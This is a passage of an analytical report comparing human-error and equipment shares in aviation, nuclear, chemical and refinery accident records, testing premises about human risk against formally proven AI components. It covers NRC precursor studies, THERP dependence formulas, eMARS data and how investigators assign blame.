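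Delayed investigations also affect the totals. IATA found that states had completed only 63 percent of the accident reports due for 2019–23, and 19 percent in Africa. According to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), a growing number of accidents are classed as "Other End State", often because the final report is missing or incomplete. Any estimate of the share of recent accidents attributed to human error therefore relies disproportionately on accidents in countries with well-funded investigators, where flying is also safer.

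### Did the shares reverse?

Putting the main figures together shows how little the counts have in common. A dash means that the source gives no comparable figure.

| Accidents | Rule for counting | People | Aircraft | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and foreign, late 1920s | Not stated | At least 50% | About 20% | *Growing Safer* |
| US airlines, 1934–38 | One direct cause | 62% (pilots and mechanics) | 31% | Humphreys and colleagues |
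| Fatal accidents among these | One direct cause | – | At least 11% | Humphreys and colleagues |
| US non-airline, late 1937 | Probably divided among causes | 55% (pilots) | – | Woodward |
| US airlines, fatal, 1964–69 | Any causal factor | 58% (pilots) | – | Kowalsky and colleagues |
| Jet hull losses, first thirty years | Primary cause | 70–77% (crews) | – | Weener |
| US airlines, 1983–2002 | Any factor | 32% (pilots) | 21% | Baker and colleagues |
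| Worldwide, fatal, 2002–11 | Primary cause | 52% (mostly crews) | 13% | UK Civil Aviation Authority |
| Large jets, fatal, 2016–25 | Type of event | – | 16% | Boeing |

For airlines, the 80/20 reversal did not happen at any time since the late 1920s. At most there was a smaller shift. Among fatal accidents, the aircraft's share was at least 11 percent in the 1930s and 13 to 16 percent in this century. The 11 percent represents only three accidents, so the true share could have been a good deal higher or lower, but it was nowhere near 80 percent. The apparent drop from 31 to 13 percent comes from comparing all airline accidents in 1934–38 with only fatal accidents in 2002–11.

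In private flying, the share of accidents attributed to people seems to have been above half since the 1930s. The rise from 55 percent in 1937 to as much as 83 percent in the 1960s may be real, but much of it could come from a looser counting rule, because the later figure includes every accident in which the pilot was partly responsible.

The death rate did change. Woodward reports 51 deaths among 1,267,580 US airline passengers in 1937, or about 40 per million. IATA's worldwide measure of the risk of dying on a flight averaged 0.12 per million in 2021–25. The two measures are not quite the same, but the risk has clearly fallen by a factor of roughly 300.

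A fall of that size must include accidents caused by people. If the aircraft's share of the risk really was 31 percent in 1937 and is 13 percent now, the risk from everything else has still fallen about 270-fold. Even if the shares had reversed, as in the saying, the risk from human error would be more than 80 times lower than it was. Human-caused accidents became rarer at roughly the same pace as mechanical ones, and aviation gives no reason to treat users' mistakes as a fixed risk that better machinery and procedures cannot reduce.

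## Operators and latent errors in nuclear plant records

Airlines have had enough crashes to sort by cause, but commercial nuclear reactors have had only a handful of accidents with core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats until it melts or breaks up. Experts have disagreed about the causes of the most famous, Chernobyl, which official investigators at first blamed mainly on the operators before giving more weight to the reactor's design. The nuclear record therefore consists mostly of *precursors*, events that could have led to core damage but did not.

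The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has looked for precursors to core damage since 1979. Under the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, a precursor can be an upset, such as an emergency shutdown or a loss of outside power, or a period in which safety equipment was broken or unavailable and nothing else went wrong. After an upset, analysts calculate the chance that the plant would have gone on to core damage, given everything that had failed. For broken or unavailable equipment, they calculate how much the problem raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

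Because the calculation includes how long a fault lasts, a mistake that stays hidden can matter more than one that looks worse. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes two minor events, neither of which reached the threshold. At the Watts Bar plant in May 2024, a control-room operator closed the wrong valve and disabled half of a cooling system while the other half was out of service for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later. At the Cooper plant in July 2022, workers replacing a pump overtightened a nut because their instructions left out the manufacturer's directions. Nobody noticed until the pump overheated in use four weeks later. Eight of the ten precursors listed for 2024 were equipment faults, which lasted between 92 days and a year.

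Counting precursors can also mislead because some carry far more risk than others. Hunter lists 74 for 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total since the NRC began looking for them. Two of these account for about 65 percent of the calculated risk. If people had caused the other 72 and had no part in those two, the human share would be 97 percent by count but about 35 percent by risk.

### 270 errors in 37 events

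For the NRC's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events*, Gertman, Hallbert and colleagues (2002) studied 48 events at US plants, nearly all from 1992 to 1997. They set aside 11 events in which they found no human action among the direct root causes. In the other 37, they found 270 human errors. They classified an error as active if it set off the event or occurred during the response, and as latent otherwise.

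| Kind of error | Latent | Active | Share of the 37 events | Share of all 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 31 | 41 | 54% | 42% |
| Design and design changes | 67 | 3 | 81% | 63% |
| Maintenance | 54 | 4 | 76% | 58% |
| Procedures | 25 | 1 | 38% | 29% |
| Failure to act on known or detectable problems | 33 | 0 | 41% | 31% |
| Management and supervision | 10 | 1 | 30% | 23% |
| **Total** | **220** | **50** | | |

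The last column puts the 11 events back, on the assumption that they contained none of these errors.

Latent errors outnumbered active ones by more than four to one. Even in the operators' own department, 31 of the 72 errors were latent, and about half of those were gaps in knowledge or training. Most of the 270 errors were minor and could not have caused an event alone, which fits Reason's account that accidents happen when several weaknesses coincide.

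The most serious event, at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas in January 1996, combined several errors. Ice crystals blocked the cooling-water intake. A pipe meant to warm the intake was badly designed, engineers had not properly tested the plant's assumptions about icing, and the company had not acted on warnings from the rest of the industry. The crew failed to recognize the ice and declared equipment fit for use without an engineering evaluation. By the review's calculation, the chance of core damage was about 1 in 190, nearly 25,000 times the normal figure. Wolf Creek accounted for about 40 percent of the total added risk in the 23 events for which Gertman and colleagues could calculate it.

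Leaving out the 11 events does not change the ratio of latent to active errors, because those events contributed no errors of either kind. But the NRC review also reports that human error was present in every event analysed, and this follows from the way the 37 were chosen. With the 11 included, human error was present in 37 of 48 events, or 77 percent. Even that is probably too high for precursors in general, because Gertman and colleagues favoured events with thorough documentation and a noteworthy human role, which they acknowledge "naturally skews the results".

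The review's best-known figure is that human error contributed 62 percent of the added risk on average, but the percentages it lists for the 23 events average 92. The analysts probably counted the 11 excluded events as zeros, which brings the average down to 62.

Both averages rest on a rule that is generous in attributing failures to people. For each failed component, the analysts asked five questions, such as whether poor maintenance or the staff's technical knowledge had influenced the likelihood of failure. If any answer was yes, they set the human contribution to that failure at 100 percent. Under this rule, 19 of the 23 events counted as entirely human. A pump that wore out partly from age and partly from neglect would count as an entirely human failure, even though better metal might also have prevented it.

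The review also did not try to measure what people did right, as Gertman and colleagues say, although operating crews brought every event under control. A study that counts only errors can't show whether a plant would be safer with less human involvement.

### Event reports from other countries

The Chinese study *Statistics and Analysis of WANO Human Factor Events* (Zhang and Zhao, 2005) reviewed 940 reports made from 1993 to 2002 to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body through which plants share their experience. It classed 551 of them, or 59 percent, as related to human error. Because the sample includes the other 389 reports, it gives a better estimate of the human share than the NRC review does. The share is well below the more than 90 percent sometimes quoted for nuclear accidents, though reportable events and accidents are different things.

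Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of human errors in nuclear power plant event reports*, classified errors in 190 reports from Chinese plants between 2007 and 2020. They found active errors in 53 percent of the events and latent errors in 92 percent, so at least 45 percent involved both. Latent errors were more common here too, but by less than two to one. This ratio differs from the American one partly because Zhang and colleagues counted events, while Gertman and colleagues counted individual errors, and a single American event could contain 20 errors.

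Zhang and colleagues also found that events with latent errors became less frequent as plants aged, and identified the first five years of operation as a high-risk period. The decline may have occurred because new plants start with design and construction mistakes, which staff then find and correct. Staff may also have become more experienced or changed what they reported. If the decline came from correcting design and construction mistakes, most of these errors were there before the operators arrived, and persistent testing can remove them.

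The researchers trace a path from organizational processes through poor supervision and working conditions to the errors of individual workers. This resembles Reason's account, but it is not fully independent support for it because they used a version of Shappell and Wiegmann's classification system, which already arranges causes in roughly that order.

### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania combined an equipment fault, a latent error and an active error. Early on 28 March 1979, unit 2 lost the water supply to its steam generators, and pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened correctly but stuck open when it should have closed.

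A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. But the light showed only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The plant had added the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier.

No instrument measured the water level in the core. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the operators judged it by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. Because that level was high, they assumed that water covered the core, but water was pouring out through the valve. They turned off a pump that had started automatically to add water. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* reports that more than 800 gallons a minute were then leaving the system and only 50 were going in.

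In the first 100 minutes, the reactor lost more than a third of its coolant. The valve remained open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and part of the core melted. The accident would have been a minor nuisance if the valve had closed, if the operators had realized it was open and shut a backup valve, or if they had left the emergency pumps running.

Three Mile Island therefore counts toward both the human share and the equipment share. An investigator who named only a primary cause, and followed the aviation habit of choosing the last event in the sequence, would pick the operators. The record would then omit the light and the operators' training, which had never specifically covered the danger of coolant boiling in the core. These conditions don't excuse every decision that morning, but they make it much easier to understand why the operators turned off the pump.

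### People inside a risk model

Engineers estimate the chance of core damage with a *probabilistic risk assessment*. They list the combinations of failures that would damage the core, give each failure a probability, multiply the probabilities within each combination and add up the results. *Human reliability analysis* supplies the probabilities for people, such as the chance that a crew fails to start a backup pump in time. The NRC review cites an earlier survey in which one human action, switching the emergency pumps to reuse water collected at the bottom of the building, figured in 1 to 16 percent of the calculated core damage frequency at pressurized-water reactors. At some plants a single human action figured in as much as 40 percent.

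The multiplication goes wrong if one person's mistake makes another's more likely. The standard correction comes from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann (1983) set out in *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Suppose a technician has to reopen a valve after maintenance and a colleague has to check it, and each fails 1 time in 100. If *k* is the colleague's usual chance of failing, THERP gives five formulas for the chance that the colleague fails once the technician has already failed:

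| Dependence | Formula | Colleague fails, given the technician did | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) / 20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) / 7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + *k*) / 2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

High dependence might apply if the colleague stood beside the technician, saw that the job looked finished and signed the form. The chance that both fail is then about half the chance that the technician fails, whereas with an independent check it would be one hundredth.

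Training the colleague would also help little. Under high dependence, cutting *k* from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 lowers the joint probability by only about 1 percent, compared with 90 percent if the two people's errors were independent. Separating the two people would work better, for example by having the colleague test the flow through the valve without knowing what the technician recorded. The same reasoning would apply to a hospital that asked two pharmacists to approve each AI-written order, if the second could see that the first had already approved it.

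All five formulas have the form *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *a*, the degree of dependence, is 0, 5, 14.3, 50 or 100 percent. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that these values never had a documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for four decades.

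Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from an experiment in which students raised a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 percent power. For eight pairs of steps, they compared how often both steps failed with how often the earlier one failed. The estimates ranged from 20 to 100 percent, so no single level fits. They are uncertain because each pair had only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials.

These estimates of dependence are probably also too high. Yang and Park set *k* at 1 in 1,000, a standard value from another method, because they thought the students' own failure rates already included some dependence. But students failed one of the steps about a third of the time, and using that rate for *k* would lower the estimate for one pair from 53 percent to about 30 percent. Some of the apparent dependence may come from the step being hard.

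### Organizations in the models

Dependence between two workers is easier to model than the influence of the company that employs them. Ghosh and Apostolakis argue in their 2005 review, *Organizational Contributions to Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, that risk assessments do not explicitly include organizational factors. They discuss the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where inspectors discovered in 2002 that leaking boric acid had corroded away about 70 pounds of steel from the reactor vessel's lid, in places leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold the pressure. The corrosion had continued for years despite warning signs such as clogged air filters. One of the related problems listed in the company's own analysis was a bonus scheme that rewarded senior staff more for production than for safety.

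A policy like that can weaken many parts of a plant at once. Ghosh and Apostolakis cite an event in which an organization's badly set priorities led to faults in two unrelated systems, a boiler and a steam valve. A model that treats the faults as independent will multiply their probabilities and underestimate the chance of both occurring.

The models capture some of the organization's influence indirectly. If poor maintenance makes pumps fail more often, the failure rates that analysts take from past experience will be higher, but the models will treat the extra failures as equipment failures. Gertman and colleagues noted that nobody knew how much equipment downtime came from human error and how much from random faults. Dividing a plant's calculated risk into human and machine shares would therefore count many mistakes by mechanics and managers as machine risk.

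Researchers have proposed several ways to include organizational factors in risk estimates. The "omega factor" method divides a component's failure rate into an inherent part and a part due to the organization. Its developers examined ten years of reports on one type of safety pump and attributed 75 percent of the events to organizational factors such as weak procedures or training. Another method, the Work Process Analysis Model, adjusts the probability of combined failures that share a work process, such as maintenance. In a preliminary case study, this doubled the estimated frequency of core damage, though the adjustment relied partly on experts' judgments of how much each factor mattered. Ghosh and Apostolakis concluded that no method was generally accepted and that it was unclear how much leaving out organizational factors distorted the results.

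Later work has concentrated on dependence between individual actions. *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, Hamza's 2024 dissertation, describes progress since THERP as slow. According to Yang and Park, the alternatives to THERP's formulas have mostly stayed at the research stage. Hamza proposes linking actions through the conditions they share, which could capture some effects of a company's decisions. Future reactors may need operators less in an emergency, but they will still need designers and maintenance staff.

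### Premises 1 and 3 in the nuclear record

Premise 1 was that people came to dominate the accident record as machines became reliable. The nuclear figures support a version of the claim that people dominate the record, since people were involved in 59 percent of the international reports and 77 percent of a sample chosen partly for its human errors. The figures do not show that this changed over time, because none of these studies includes an earlier period in which machines caused most events.

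The large human share cited from the nuclear record consists mainly of errors by designers, mechanics and managers, not operators. Active errors in operations, the kind that the argument compares with AI users' mistakes, made up 41 of the 270 errors in the NRC review, or 15 percent. That is a share of errors, not of risk, and a single wrong decision can be decisive, as Three Mile Island shows.

Premise 3, that component proofs don't address the human causes, holds up fairly well. No proof about a piece of software would have made a company act on a warning or taught a crew to recognize ice. Proofs could have caught some of the 70 design errors, those where engineers built something that did not meet its specification. But at Three Mile Island the light went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, as its designers intended. A proof that the light worked this way would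 have been correct throughout the accident, and the operators would still have misread the light.

The nuclear record supports the claim that proofs leave a large residual risk from people more strongly than the claim that users will be responsible for that risk.

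## People and equipment in chemical and refinery accident records

Airlines fly a limited number of aircraft types under broadly similar rules, while refineries and chemical works differ much more from one another. Many have old and new equipment side by side, and one unit may run automatically while workers open the next unit's valves by hand. Premise 1 suggests that people come to dominate an accident record only as machines become reliable. If so, equipment should still cause a large share of accidents at these plants. *Flight safety assessment based on an integrated human reliability quantification approach* nevertheless put people's part in petrochemical accidents at more than 80 percent, but European accident reports suggest a figure little more than half as high.

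### Europe's accident database

Most of the European evidence comes from eMARS, the Major Accident Reporting System. The European Union set it up in 1982 under the Seveso Directive, a law on sites that hold large amounts of dangerous substances. According to the European Commission, EU countries must report any accident at these sites that meets the law's criteria for a major accident, and some non-EU countries report voluntarily. National authorities enter the reports, and the public version omits the names of companies and places to encourage candour. The European Environment Agency took over the database in January 2026 but did not change what reports must contain.

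Ahmad (2015), in *Lessons learned from past accidents*, explains that an accident is reportable if it causes at least one death, six injuries that need hospital treatment, or 2 million euros of damage on the site, or if it releases a large enough quantity of a dangerous substance. Countries can also report near misses that provide useful lessons.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) counts 11,059 Seveso sites in 2022. For 2019 to 2022, the accident database had published 62 major accidents, 24 near misses and one other event. That is about 1.4 major accidents per 1,000 sites per year. The report's conclusion gives 22 major accidents a year, but that figure matches the yearly average for all 87 events, not for the 62 major accidents. Both counts will grow as countries finish their investigations. Sites are also a crude measure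 of exposure, since a fuel depot and a refinery each count as one.

### How often reports name people

For a doctoral thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, Ahmad read eMARS reports on 438 accidents in the chemical process industry between 1988 and 2012. A human or organizational factor was a cause of 197 of them, or 45 percent. Ahmad defined these factors broadly, counting weak training, poor procedures and bad design as well as mistakes at the controls, but still found none in more than half of the accidents.

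Ahmad also compared the two halves of the period:

| Period | Accidents | With a human or organizational cause | Without | Share with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2000 | 240 | 103 | 137 | 43% |
| 2000–2012 | 198 | 94 | 104 | 47% |

Accidents with a human or organizational cause fell by 9 percent and those without one fell by 24 percent, so the share with such a cause rose, as premise 1 predicts. Ahmad suggests that better process control also made plants more complex, which gave people more ways to make mistakes. But the rise in the share is small. If the true share had stayed the same, samples of this size would differ by at least this much about a third of the time.

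An earlier analysis by Nivolianitou and colleagues, which Ahmad cites, covered accidents from 1985 to 2001. Human factors were the only cause of 19 percent and a partial cause of another 21 percent, while equipment failure caused about 44 percent. If equipment was the other cause in the mixed cases, it contributed to as many as 65 percent of the accidents.

The most quotable figures are much higher. Yang, Demichela and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions and Consequences Coming from Human and Organizational Factors to the Accidents*, report that human errors contributed to 40 percent of recorded accidents and organizational factors to 93 percent. They started with 1,128 eMARS cases but kept only the 532 that named a human or organizational factor, much as the NRC's review of nuclear events set aside those without human errors. They then listed 1,010 entries for organizational factors, several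 for some accidents. The 93 percent is the share of these entries that were not blank or unknown (939 of 1,010), rather than a share of accidents.

Including the discarded cases changes the results. The table is based on the assumption that each of the 71 blank entries represents one accident with no organizational factor.

| Factor named | Cases | Share of the 532 | Share of all 1,128 |
|---|---|---|---|
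| Operator error | 199 | 37% | 18% |
| Any human error, including operator error | 215 | 40% | 19% |
| Any organizational factor | 461 | 87% | 41% |
| Either kind | 532 | 100% | 47% |

The 47 percent is close to Ahmad's 45 percent, as expected, since the two samples overlap. On the same assumption, 144 accidents involved both human and organizational factors, and only 71 (6 percent of the total) involved human error alone. The most common organizational factors were inadequate procedures or management (223) and plant design (167). In many aviation tables, a design fault would be classed as an aircraft factor.

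### Reports that stop at the equipment

People may have contributed to an accident even if the report names no human factor. Wood (2018), in *Analysing Accidents and Lessons Learned*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, graded the lessons that authorities drew from 108 accidents between 2010 and 2017. The grades measure how far the analysis went, not what caused the accidents. About 40 percent of the reports gave only technical lessons, such as those about a hole in a tank. Nearly 60 percent discussed how the company managed safety, and 18 of the 108 also discussed wider organizational questions. Wood thinks it unlikely that a simple technical mistake caused most accidents this serious.

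The form that investigators fill in also seems to affect what they record. Finland's reports contained the most signs of organizational trouble, and at least three of them followed a template with a place for organizational factors. A country could raise its recorded human share by adopting such a template, without any change in its plants.

The shares of 45 and 47 percent are therefore probably too low. But deeper investigations would most likely add more errors by managers and designers than by operators, because an operator's slip just before a fire is easier to find than a cut to the maintenance budget years earlier.

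### Barriers that failed in Dutch accidents

Dutch researchers ask which protection failed in an accident and why, so they do not have to attribute it to either people or equipment. *Presenting RIVM's Publically Available Database of Dutch Major Hazard Chemical Accidents* (Kooi, Bellamy and Manuel, 2019) describes 330 accidents at Dutch Seveso sites that the Labour Inspectorate investigated between 2004 and 2018. Only about a tenth were serious enough that they had to be reported to the EU, so the sample includes many smaller accidents that would not be in eMARS.

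For each accident the analysts list the safety barriers that failed, in order. They then record whether the company had failed to provide the barrier, use it, maintain it or supervise it, and which part of its management was responsible. Kooi and colleagues published figures for 322 of the accidents. The first line of defence keeps a process within its normal limits, and 359 of its barriers failed:

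| Barrier | Failures | Not provided | Not used | Not maintained | Not supervised | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before start-up | 68 | 31% | 53% | 6% | 7% | 3% |
| Control of flow | 49 | 20% | 37% | 20% | 10% | 12% |
| Control of corrosion and other decay | 44 | 25% | 9% | 55% | 2% | 9% |
| All 18 barriers | 359 | 29% | 30% | 27% | 5% | 9% |

The "not used" column, with 30 percent of the failures, comes closest to counting mistakes by the workers on the spot. Most of the other failures involved protections that were missing or in poor repair. The most common management weakness was in plans and procedures, which was present in 36 percent of the failures, followed by competence at 21 percent.

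The second line of defence is the chance to notice and correct a problem. In 49 percent of the accidents nothing indicated the problem, and in about half of those cases the company had never provided an indicator. In another 38 percent there was an indication, but people failed to detect the problem, diagnose it or take the right action. The analysts could not classify the remaining 13 percent. An operator cannot respond to a rise in pressure that no instrument shows, so investigators who stop at the last person involved can mistake a missing gauge for inattention.

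Many accidents came from several failures in combination, so Kooi and colleagues warn against assigning each one a single "direct" or "primary" cause.

### Control systems and the people who specify them

Automatic controls take some tasks away from operators, but people still have to decide what the controls should do. HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, examines why control systems fail. It covers 34 incidents, of which 12 get a full description, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004). They include gas releases, an acid spill, a drilling rig that tilted and several cases in which machines crushed or trapped workers. HSE assigned each incident's primary cause to a phase in the life of the control system:

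| Phase | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |

In 65 percent of the incidents, the main mistake came before the system entered service. Operation and maintenance together account for only 15 percent, so operators alone must account for less. The specification figure matters for premise 3 because if engineers forgot to specify that a machine must stop when someone opens its guard, a component proof of the software would succeed and the machine would still injure people.

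The sample is small, and HSE chose the cases to show that straightforward precautions would have prevented them, so it may not be typical. The analysis dates from 1995, but HSE kept it unchanged in 2003 because it judged that the findings still applied despite advances in control technology.

### Accidents with every kind of cause

*Learning from major accidents to improve system design*, by Moura, Beer and colleagues, classifies 238 major accidents from several high-technology industries. It codes an investigation report for each accident against 53 categories from CREAM, a method for analysing human reliability. The categories cover people, technology and organizations, and an accident can fall into any number of them. At least 98 of the reports are public, according to Moura and colleagues' *README MATA-D*, so other researchers can check part of the coding. The dataset covers only accidents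 serious enough to get a full investigation, and it cannot be used to calculate an accident rate.

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005 shows why such coding is useful. On 23 March, workers were restarting a tower that separates components of petrol. They pumped liquid in for about three hours while the valve that should have let it out stayed closed. The level gauge covered only the bottom few feet of the tower and wrongly showed the level falling, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Liquid overflowed through a vent and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

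At Texas City, the control-room operator was running three units alone, although a staffing study had recommended a second operator for start-ups. The operator had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The accident would not have happened if the crew had opened the valve in time. With a working gauge or alarm, they would have known to open it, and a second, rested operator would probably have noticed that liquid was going in and none was coming out. Different analysts counting accidents by primary cause could put Texas City under operators, instruments or management. Wood includes it among the accidents in which people paid too little attention to warning signs.

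### How far equipment failure has receded

In the process industry, equipment failure is still one of the main causes of accidents. Between 1985 and 2001 it caused more accidents than human factors did, and Ahmad's later figures show at most a slight shift towards human factors. The European Commission's *Summary of incidents from eMARS* gives examples from 2021 and 2022. An electrical fault started a fire that caused 11 million euros of damage, and a corroded valve let 113 tonnes of acid into the ground and a sewer. In the second case somebody had fitted a replacement made of an incompatible material, so a fuller report might also list a maintenance error. At a refinery, one person died after someone opened a valve without authorization during maintenance.

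Part of the contrast with aviation comes from which accidents the records include. The modern aviation figures mostly describe fatal accidents or destroyed aircraft, whereas eMARS also includes large spills and costly fires, and only 21 of its 87 events from 2019 to 2022 involved deaths. Among American airline accidents in the 1930s, the aircraft seems to have accounted for a much smaller share of fatal accidents than of all accidents. Equipment might likewise account for a smaller share of fatal chemical accidents than of all recorded ones.

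Under any counting rule, the two kinds of work also differ in whether someone is always operating the equipment when it fails. An airliner in flight always has a crew, who can often save the aircraft after a part fails, so investigators can ask whether the crew should have done better. A pipe can corrode for years and then leak while nobody is operating it. Kooi and colleagues describe accidents of this kind, in which corrosion control is the only safety function to fail. Investigators may find no operator's action to blame for such a leak.

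The process industry includes plants with quite different problems, so a single human share for the whole industry is an average that is hard to compare with aviation's. In the Dutch data, checks before start-up were the barrier that failed most often at storage sites, accounting for 33 percent of first-line failures. At refineries, the largest category was corrosion and other decay, at 20 percent.

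Premise 1 therefore holds only weakly for chemical and refinery accidents. Human involvement in the broadest sense appears in the records of somewhat under half of the accidents, and people probably played a part in more. But operator error is recorded in only 18 percent of cases, and there is no good evidence in the records that this share has grown.

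## What investigators mean by human error

Every human share quoted so far depends on where someone drew the line between people and equipment. Premise 2 is that the share reflects the real causes of accidents rather than the way investigators habitually count them. That is hard to judge without knowing why investigators draw the line where they do.

### A cracked gear and an undecided pilot

In the 1920s the US Army, the Navy and the Department of Commerce had trouble comparing their aircraft accident records because organizations used different definitions. NACA set up a committee to write common ones. Under the method in NACA's *Aircraft Accidents* (1928), investigators assigned each cause a percentage of the accident, and the percentages added up to 100.

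The committee illustrated the method with an invented seaplane accident. The engine stopped at 200 feet, above a spit of land with the open sea on one side and a bay on the other. The pilot could land into the wind on the sea or across the wind on the bay. The pilot headed for the sea, then turned toward the bay at 100 feet, held the nose too high in the turn, stalled and spun into the land. The crash killed the passenger. A gear in the magneto, which makes the ignition spark, had lost its teeth. The first tooth had broken at a visible crack left over from manufacture.

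The committee attributed 25 percent of the accident to "materiel" (equipment) and 75 percent to the pilot, who had missed two chances to land safely. It divided the pilot's share into 35 percent for error of judgment and 40 percent for poor technique.

These percentages can't measure how much each cause contributed, because the accident needed both. Without the crack the engine would have kept running, and without the botched turn the seaplane would probably have landed safely. The committee wrote of dividing "responsibility", so the 75 percent is closer to a judgment of the pilot than to a physical quantity. Holloway and Johnson explain in *A Look at Aircraft Accident Analysis in the Early Days* that most investigators have since given up percentages. American and Canadian investigators still distinguish causes from contributing factors, but they leave it to the courts to divide liability.

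The committee admitted that its line between personnel and materiel was "more or less arbitrary", because one can trace every defect in an aircraft to somebody's error in operation, inspection, maintenance, manufacture or design. It counted only the people operating the aircraft as personnel, since it wanted to draw attention to faulty equipment. In the part of its form on underlying causes, the committee attributed the cracked gear to faulty inspection at the factory, so by underlying cause the accident was 100 percent human.

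Several of the committee's rules made it easier to blame the pilot. Weather counted as a cause only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen and avoided it. A crash in a forced landing counted against the engine only if a safe landing had been impossible. Otherwise it would probably count against the pilot. An error of judgment was any decision "not the best possible under existing circumstances", a standard that few people meet even in ordinary conditions. Fatigue was classed as a temporary disease or defect, so if an airline's roster had exhausted a pilot, the form had no obvious place to record the airline's part.

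The committee also noticed that sorting accidents by cause showed only that pilots' errors were responsible for more than half of them, which suggested no remedy. Sorting the same accidents by type showed that tail spins were by far the most common kind among fatal accidents. Designers could make aircraft less likely to spin, and instructors could teach pilots to recover.

### Where the search stops

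The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen described how investigators decide where to stop tracing an accident's causes. They work backwards from the damage, asking what caused each event, and this search has no natural end. Under what Rasmussen called a *stop rule*, they end it when they run out of information, when they reach a familiar kind of event that seems explanation enough, or when they reach something they know how to fix.

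In the seaplane case, a flying school would probably stop tracing causes at the stall, because it can teach pilots to avoid stalls. An engine manufacturer would stop at the crack or at the inspector who missed it. Both accounts would be true, and they would attribute different shares of the accident to human error. Stopping somewhere is reasonable, because nobody can act on an endless chain of causes, but the share investigators report depends partly on what they are able to change.

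A new remedy can therefore alter the causes that investigators record, as Treat and colleagues acknowledged in the case of radar-triggered brakes.

Familiar explanations for accidents also change over time. According to *Safer Systems*, a review of safety training, people in the 1970s mostly saw accidents as uncontrolled releases of energy, and from the 1980s they increasingly pointed to what somebody had done wrong. Blaming workers was not new, however. In *Employees*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker writes that an Oxford psychologist, Vernon, studied 50,000 injuries before the Second World War and attributed them mainly to workers' carelessness and inattention. It is now more common to look beyond the worker. *Critical Human and Organizational Factors for Structural Safety*, a paper on Dutch construction, describes human error as a symptom of trouble higher up in the system. Investigators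 who accept this will keep looking until they reach management, so their records will contain more organizational factors even if the accidents are the same.

### Hindsight and the nearest person

Some critics think investigators stop tracing causes at operators for worse reasons than convenience. Dekker, in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents*, points to hindsight, which means investigators know more about an accident than the people involved did. NACA's committee could see that either landing would have worked, but the pilot had to choose while losing height with a dead engine, and didn't know that hesitating would matter more than the choice.

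Dekker also draws on David Woods and colleagues, who found that people use "human error" to mean a judgment, a cause, a process or an effect. When an investigator writes that a crew failed to recognize ice, the phrase might describe what happened, explain why it happened or criticize the crew, and a table of human errors counts all of these together. Woods and colleagues also argue that people mostly apply the label after a bad outcome, so the same act would go unrecorded if it turned out well.

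Richard Holden, a human-factors researcher, emphasizes the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to explain what other people do by their character rather than their situation. This makes the person nearest the accident easy to blame. He also warns that even investigators who look past the operator may miss causes if they picture an accident as a single chain of events. They may name a human act as the immediate cause and then investigate only what led to that act. They might find a tired crew and a bad roster but miss a fault that had nothing to do with the crew.

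### What 114 American reports blamed

If investigators habitually stop at the nearest person, many official reports should blame individuals and nobody else. Holloway and Johnson, in *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, looked for such reports among all 114 full accident reports that the NTSB adopted from 1996 to 2004. These covered aviation, rail, road, marine, pipeline and hazardous-materials accidents. Working separately, the two researchers divided the NTSB's stated causes into single items and classified each one. They counted operators and maintenance workers as individuals, companies and regulators as organizations, and design and manufacturing faults as equipment. The ranges show where their results differed:

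| Group | Share of all causes | Reports naming at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 49–50% | 77–83% |
| Individuals | 31–32% | 59–67% |
| Equipment | 16–17% | 41–46% |
| Other | 2–3% | 8–11% |

In 15 or 16 of the reports, investigators blamed individuals but no organization, while in 33 or 40 they blamed organizations but no individual. In the pipeline accidents, individuals accounted for 9 to 21 percent of the causes. Holloway and Johnson classified a cause as human error when in doubt, so they probably did not overstate the role of organizations.

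This is good evidence that the NTSB's major investigations looked well beyond the operator. But Holloway and Johnson studied only full reports and make no claims about the shorter accident briefs, where an investigator has less room to trace causes back to a company.

Aviation reports were also more likely to name individuals but no organization. Both researchers found this in 9 of the 30 aviation reports, compared with 6 or 7 of the 84 reports from the other five fields. Crews may matter more in aviation accidents, or aviation investigators may have stopped looking for causes sooner, but the counts don't show which explanation is right.

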